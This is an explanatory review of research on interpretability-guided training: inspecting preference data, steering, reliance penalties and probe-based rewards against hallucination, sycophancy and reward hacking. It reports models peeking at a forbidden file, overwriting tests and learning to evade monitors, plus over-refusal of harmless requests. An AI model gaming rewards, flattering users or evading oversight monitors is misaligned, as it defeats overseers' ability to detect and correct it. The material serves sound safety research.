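Developers can use these methods only if they already know which trait to block. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find the unwanted lessons in the data before training. They studied preference data, where each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. DPO, a common training method, makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The two responses differ in many ways, and the data doesn't record which difference was the reason for the choice.

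The researchers used Dolci, a large open collection of such data, and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and recorded which features were active in each response. Related features went into one group, so that a group might stand for refusing or for religious topics. For every pair of responses, they gave each group a score u, which is positive if its features appear more in the chosen response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs by what the responses were about, regardless of which one was chosen. For each topic and feature group, they then computed

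Δ = average u for this topic − average u for all other pairs

Suppose the refusal features average −0.30 for dangerous requests and 0.05 everywhere else. Then Δ is −0.35, and training will probably make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the average for other pairs corrects for differences that aren't specific to dangerous requests. For example, chosen responses may be longer in general, and longer responses activate more features.

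To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the data and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual ones. A second version of the method starts from groups of similar prompts and can find rarer lessons. Its predictions accounted for 58%, perhaps because some of these groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

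The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used prompts from Dolci itself and measured the changes with the same features. A high figure therefore partly means that training made the model's responses more like the chosen ones. The specific predictions are better evidence. The method found many pairs that would teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and after training the model did worse on separate safety tests. The second version found that the data rewarded flattery in answers to speculative physics questions and web links in answers about sensitive subjects. Both became more common after training, and nearly all the links were made up.

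### Removing the lesson once someone has found it

Bhalla and colleagues treat filtering, prompting and steering as versions of one idea. In theory, the ideal result of training on a reward is a model π* that satisfies

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) · Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here π₀ is the model before training, cᵢ(x, y) measures how strongly response y to prompt x shows concept i, and β controls how close the trained model has to stay to π₀. If a prompt or steering vector already makes π₀ favour a concept during training, the weights don't have to change to produce that concept's term. Filtering instead removes the term from the data. Developers can also subtract the term from the reward, using a score read from the model's activations.

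The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, but they often aren't. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from picking up one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables. Filtering out individual tokens and correcting the reward worked best overall, but acting on one habit usually reduced the others too. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise but had less effect, possibly because each feature covered only some uses of, say, bold text.

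The researchers compared how the methods affected safety in four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Correcting the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can stop the data from teaching a bad lesson, but it can't teach the opposite. Steering the chosen responses worked poorly and weakened the refusal direction. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, where the unwanted lesson was that refusing is bad.

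The rarer behaviours were harder to remove. For each of four behaviours, the best method reduced it on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. Another of the four was writing fan fiction on questionable themes, which the model still learned to do more after the researchers filtered out the matching examples. They later found a much larger set of such stories in data from an earlier training stage, so preference training may have strengthened an existing behaviour.

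### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Filtering is even harder when the examples look harmless. In 2026, Blank and colleagues noticed that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic during preference training, although hardly any of its training examples looked sycophantic. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after being told that the answer was wrong.

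Fel and colleagues used a language model to judge the training responses, and it classified fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic. More of these were rejected responses than chosen ones, so on their own they should have made the trained model slightly less sycophantic. The increase in sycophancy probably came from differences between the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B wrote most of the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote most of the rejected ones, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Training on thousands of these pairs may pull a model towards the larger one's habits in general, including those that don't show in any single pair.

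The researchers left the data unchanged and added the penalty on reliance that they had used for bird backgrounds. Here the readout was the preference margin, which measures how much more the model favours the chosen response than the rejected one. They took the direction for sycophancy from OLMo as it was before preference training. The model could still represent sycophancy, but the penalty discouraged it from preferring a response for being sycophantic.

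With the Gradient × Input penalty, the model with 7 billion weights stayed close to its earlier level of sycophancy and kept nearly all of the gains from preference training on six benchmarks. The penalty also worked at similar strengths on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Preventative steering with the same direction did fairly well. Filtering out up to 30,000 pairs, correcting the reward and inoculation prompting did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only because the model learns less of everything. The Shuffle penalty, which had been the best at a middle layer for birds, also failed. Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need some visible trace of the behaviour in the data, but haven't tested this directly.

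The test counts every changed answer, so a model that keeps its wrong answers when challenged would also score well. This matters less here because the aim was to return to the earlier level, not to reach zero.

It is also unclear what the sycophancy direction represents in the training data. The words that activated it most strongly showed much the same pattern as those for a random direction. A language model that labelled these words without knowing which direction they came from mostly described formatting and sentence boundaries. Yet adding the direction to the activations does make the model more sycophantic. The direction seems useful for changing the behaviour but poor at detecting the examples that teach it, which would explain why filtering with it achieved so little. In the bird experiments, too, the direction that best detected the background wasn't the best one to penalise.

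The methods therefore differ in what a developer has to have before training starts:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Filtering | A way to recognise the examples or words that teach the behaviour |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that makes the model show the behaviour |
| Inoculation adapter | Separate examples of the behaviour |
| Concept ablation | Directions for the concept, ideally all that the model could use |
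| Preventative steering | A direction that produces the behaviour, and a suitable strength |
| Reliance penalty | A direction along which the behaviour changes, and a suitable strength |
| Inspecting the data | A sparse autoencoder, and someone to decide which lessons are unwanted |

Filtering is the natural first choice when the bad examples are easy to recognise. It needs no access to the activations during training, and it was among the best methods for formatting habits. Developers who can't find such examples have more reason to try steering or a reliance penalty, but they first have to suspect a particular trait so they can compute a direction for it. Inspecting the data can suggest traits that nobody thought of, though it might well have missed OLMo's sycophancy because so few of the pairs showed any. Researchers knew about the sycophancy because they had tested the model before and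 after preference training.

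## Rewarding language models according to their internal signals

Preventative steering and the reliance penalty change what a model learns from existing examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and something has to score them. A program can score arithmetic or code, but checking the facts in a biography takes a person or a language model with web search, and one training run can need millions of checks. A probe costs far less to run. If a model's activations differ when it reads true and false claims, a probe can detect the difference, and its output can serve as the reward.

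### Teaching a model to correct its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. They began with about 21,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, divided Gemma's answers into almost five million claims and checked them with web search. It classified 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and couldn't determine whether the rest were supported. A typical answer had 65 claims, about 15 of them unsupported.

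The researchers then prompted Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct each unsupported claim. Gemma tried to correct nearly half of them. Gemini judged only 15% of these corrections successful, but approved 69% of the withdrawals. The researchers used all these verdicts to train four probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in an answer, another estimates the probability that a claim is false, and the other two grade corrections and withdrawals.

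Reinforcement learning then repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answer, and the probes use the copy's activations to flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The model in training sees a flagged claim and writes 32 responses to it.
4. The frozen copy reads the responses, and the probes grade them.
5. Training makes the responses with better grades more likely.

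Withdrawing a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model that earned the same for both might withdraw everything. The researchers therefore used different rewards:

reward for a correction = c

reward for a withdrawal = 0.65 · (w − λ)

Here c and w are the probes' estimates of the probability that the response succeeds, and the program clips both c and w − λ to the range 0.1 to 0.95. λ rises whenever withdrawals make up more than 40% of the responses. If w is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, a withdrawal earns 0.52, less than a correction earns with c = 0.6. The frozen Gemma also generates a written judgment of whether each response is readable and specific. Unreadable responses get −0.2 and vague ones get 0.

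Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations for a complete system in which the probes continue to monitor the trained model as it writes. For each flagged claim, the model produces 32 responses, and the program inserts the best one into the answer. By itself, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. Inserted corrections add 35 percentage points by improving the rest of the answer, because an early correction can stop the model from building on a mistake. The remaining 13 points come from the corrections and withdrawals themselves.

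Much of the benefit of inserting corrections doesn't depend on the training. According to *Features as Rewards*, a post by Goodfire, the company where the researchers work, inserting corrections already gave a benefit of 24.9 points with the untrained Gemma. The system also leaves many errors in place. The probes flag 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those flagged, the model corrects 22%, properly withdraws 36% and mishandles the rest.

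The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, and its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers, it preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of them. Occasionally, repeated corrections within one answer made the text break down.

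Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, following much the same instructions for both. Its systematic mistakes could therefore count as improvements, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. This comparison leaves out the cost of having Gemini label the probes' training data. Goodfire puts the cost of the whole training run at roughly $2,500, which is less than the paper's figure for the rewards alone, so the exact ratio between the two methods' costs is uncertain.

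The researchers also tested whether Gemma could replace the probes by grading responses itself. The untrained model wrote 256 responses to each false claim, and the researchers selected the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The probes' choices were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a ranking that the model can't express when asked. However, the probes were trained on more than 600,000 responses graded by Gemini, while Gemma was given only instructions. It would be fairer to compare the probes with a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the same grades.

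Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as Gemma's belief about a claim, but the reward only requires that output to be accurate. The probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, and they might partly do this by recognising kinds of claim that are often false, such as exact dates, regardless of what information Gemma has about the particular case. To show that the probes detect something that influences what Gemma writes, researchers would have to change the activations the probes read and see whether Gemma's claims change as well.

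### Number puzzles with a forbidden file

A probe can also supplement a reward that has a loophole. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, on a puzzle called Countdown. The model reads some numbers from a file and must combine them with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file holds the exact target, but the prompt includes an instruction not to open it.

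A solution on the nth attempt gets a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second, and failure gets 0. The model can easily get the full reward by opening the forbidden file ("peeking"), which is not penalized. With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that involved peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

Fel and colleagues then subtracted a score for cheating. They found a direction v in one of two ways. They either trained a probe to separate forbidden from permitted actions by the untrained model, or took the difference between the average activations for cheating and honest solutions to unrelated programming tasks. For each attempt, the program finds the highest score M along v at any token, compares it with the scores of the whole group of 32 attempts, and adjusts the reward:

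s = (M − average M) / standard deviation of M

new reward = reward − λ · s

The strength λ is at most 0.4. At that maximum, the reward for an attempt that peeks, succeeds immediately and has s = 1.5 drops from 1 to 0.4. The reward for an honest attempt that succeeds on the second try with s = −0.5 rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so training now reinforces the honest attempt more.

Every version of the penalty suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96–98% by the end of training. Using a random direction instead of v had no such effect, so the result depended on what v represented. The rate of honest solutions was this high partly because the puzzle's target is always the lowest number in the range. A model can learn this shortcut, which is allowed, without opening the file.

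The researchers then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with a forbidden file containing the best move. None of the models had trained on these puzzles.

| Model | Peeked | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| After ordinary training on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| With a penalty from its own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| With a penalty from a frozen model's activations | at most 0.4% | 71% |

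Some of the increase in honest solutions must come from not peeking. The untrained model solved 26% of the puzzles honestly and peeked in 30%, so it solved about 37% of those where it didn't peek. The models trained with a penalty did better than that, perhaps because Countdown had taught them to work carefully with files and repeated attempts. The frozen model in the last row, Qwen3.6-35B, is larger than the model in training, so its better result may be due to its size rather than to its being frozen.

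The internal score may also have been unnecessary here, because opening a file leaves a record. A program could have subtracted points whenever the forbidden file's name appeared in the log. The researchers did not include this penalty among their baselines. They tried discarding every attempt that opened the file, which worked in only one of three runs, but discarding is a weaker remedy than a penalty.

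*Steering RL Training* (2025) compared penalizing cheating attempts with discarding them, using programming problems where Qwen3-4B could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. With perfectly accurate labels, the penalty kept cheating at about zero, while discarding let it rise to 0.9%. The model learns nothing from a discarded attempt, so habits that go along with cheating can still grow.

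Probes add little when cheating is visible in the output. In a small arithmetic experiment, a model learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt. A program that compared the model's answer with the one in the prompt caught every case, and a probe could do no better. A probe would be more useful against cheating that looks like honest work, but the model never learned to disguise its cheating.

### Whether the probe still works afterwards

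There are two ways to train on a probe's score. One is to use it as a reward, which makes attempts with good scores more likely. The other is to put the score in the loss and let the gradient pass through the probe into the model's activations. Fel and colleagues write the difference as a sum of two terms. In simplified form, for a single score s on an attempt τ,

∇E[s(τ)] = E[ s(τ) · ∇ log π(τ) ] + E[ ∇s(τ) ]

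where π(τ) is the probability that the model writes τ. The first term changes which attempts the model writes. The second changes the score that the same attempt receives, so training can improve the number without improving the behaviour. Using the score only as a reward drops the second term. With a frozen reader that term is zero anyway, because training doesn't change the weights that produce the score.

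Fel and colleagues tested both ways on Countdown and in an experiment on harmful answers. For the harmfulness experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The reward came entirely from an internal harmfulness score, while another part of the training kept the models close to their usual behaviour. With a direction read from a frozen copy, the models' harmfulness on a standard test fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. Training through a probe, a method from Libon and others, lowered it to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained with the frozen copy also refused more harmless requests, 14–20% compared with 2–10% for the other method.

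The table shows how well probes could still detect each behaviour. The figures for peeking are balanced accuracy. Those for harmful answers are the probability that a probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| | Peeking | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, without such training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, after training through it | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
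| Original probe, after using its score as a reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New linear probe, after training through the old one | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

Training through the probe therefore caused most of the damage, and in these runs a new probe could still detect the concept. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had fallen to 0.30, so it usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. New probes still reached 0.83–0.87. In the sycophancy experiment with OLMo 3, the original direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe separated the examples perfectly. The main exception was the bird classifier, where some penalties removed so much information about the background from the last layer that new probes failed too.

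Whether a model is "still monitorable" therefore depends on the monitor. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels: the original probe, a new linear probe, a new nonlinear probe, a probe at another layer, and a separate model that reads the input or output. A developer who keeps using the original probe needs that probe to remain accurate. Switching to an original probe at another layer may not help, because in the harmfulness experiment, training through one probe also made the original probes at many other layers less accurate.

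Training a new probe requires fresh, correctly labelled examples. The researchers had these because they ran the trained models on transcripts by the untrained model and on an existing collection of harmful and safe answers. A developer worried about unnoticed misbehaviour would have no labelled examples of it. The tests also don't show whether a new probe would detect the behaviour in text the trained model wrote itself.

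### The dispute over training on signals used for oversight

The main objection to using probes in training is that developers also use them to check whether a model is safe. If a probe detects little cheating after training, the model may have stopped cheating or the probe may have stopped working, and developers can't tell which from the probe's reading alone. Goodfire describes interpretability as a possible "test set" for a model's behaviour. Critics can reply that a test set is only informative if nobody trains on it. Fel and colleagues name Mowshowitz, as well as Baker and colleagues, among those who have presented the risk as a reason to avoid such training altogether.

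Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, also say that safety monitors should not be exposed to optimisation pressure. They leave the weights alone and intervene only while the model is running. If the activation's score along the direction for cheating exceeds a threshold τ, the program brings it back down:

z′ = z − max(0, ⟨z, v⟩ − τ) · v

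With τ = 2, a score of 5 becomes 2 and a score of 1 stays the same. They report that such methods significantly reduced cheating by a model with 27 billion weights, without a comparable loss of ability. Since the model never trains against the direction, training can't make the direction a less reliable sign of cheating. But the tendency to cheat remains in the weights, so the intervention has to stay on.

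Defenders of training on probes rely heavily on applying the probes to a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire argues that the model in training therefore can't raise its score by changing its own activations and has to learn to write text that scores well. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose among its corrections. They found essentially the same success rates as with the frozen copy, but the comparison used a single training run, and they say further training might change the result.

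Even with a frozen copy as the reader, the model may learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. When Fel and colleagues continued the harmfulness training for longer, the models wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores but were unhelpful. The copy also has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the text, so its reading can show that an answer looks harmful or dishonest, but not why the model produced it.

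Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-4B three tasks where cheating could increase its reward. It could overwrite the tests in programming problems, agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses in medical chats, or fill biographies with invented facts. They trained each set-up ten times. On the programming task, when they simply subtracted points whenever a probe or a language model acting as judge detected cheating, most runs still ended in cheating because the model learned to evade the monitor.

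This happened even though no gradient passed through the probe, so using the score only as a reward does not always prevent it. Fel and colleagues' probes held up better, but over shorter training runs. Judges that read only the text also failed, so the risk of training rewarding whatever the monitor misses isn't specific to interpretability.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that knew the truth but gave the wrong answer at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, since random mistakes contain no pattern to exploit. The numbers show why even an imperfect monitor can work. Passing the tests earns 3 points and code that runs earns 0.5. If the penalty is also 3, a cheating answer gets 0.5 when the monitor catches it and 3.5 when it doesn't. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time,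 cheating is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt is worth about 1.25, even though only about 35% succeed and some get a penalty by mistake. A real monitor may start out equally accurate, but the calculation stops holding once the model finds the cases it misses.

The examples used to train the probe also mattered. The probes that failed had been trained on other tasks, while a probe trained on examples of cheating on the same programming problems suppressed the behaviour much better. This agrees with *Steering RL Training*, where a penalty from such a probe left no cheating in three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. But when Wong and colleagues used their probe in training runs with new random seeds, its readings became less reliable even in runs where cheating did not take over, so good behaviour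 at the end of training does not prove that the probe still works.

Wong and colleagues found that interventions that give the model more information about the monitor suppress cheating better but are also evaded more often. They also found that adding easier problems reduces cheating with or without a monitor. When they applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks, some designs brought cheating back to its level before training, and they do not conclude that developers should give up on monitors.

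Training on internal signals also has a conditional defence, based on human compassion. People can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing it. On this view, part of the brain's reward system responds to a belief, much as a training program might respond to a probe. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs mostly change through prediction and evidence, so a person who dislikes knowing about the suffering doesn't simply stop believing in it.

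The defence applies only if a system keeps the two kinds of learning separate. Current language models don't, since the same weights produce both what a model represents and what it does, and a reward can change any of them. Even a system that kept them separate could still alter the signal indirectly, as a person can by avoiding the news or learning not to think about the friend. The argument is a reason to look for designs where the reward can't alter the signal it depends on, but it doesn't show that training today's models on probes is safe.

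Fel and colleagues accept that training can spoil a probe but argue that developers should measure the damage rather than rule out the method. In their experiments, a suitable monitor could detect each kind of failure, except where the concept had really disappeared from a layer. They add that ordinary training can also make models harder to monitor, for example when developers notice cheating and adjust the reward until they no longer see it. These points support further research more than they support using the method in a model that people depend on.

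The language models trained on probe rewards were small, with 4 to 12 billion weights. Most runs lasted a few hundred updates at most, and the harmfulness results come from one run per setting. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether probes would remain as usable in the largest models. Both their study and the one by Prasad and colleagues come from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability is useful for training. Fel and colleagues have published their code, and Wong and colleagues have published their three tasks, so other groups could test Goodfire's frozen readers on the tasks where ordinary probe penalties failed.
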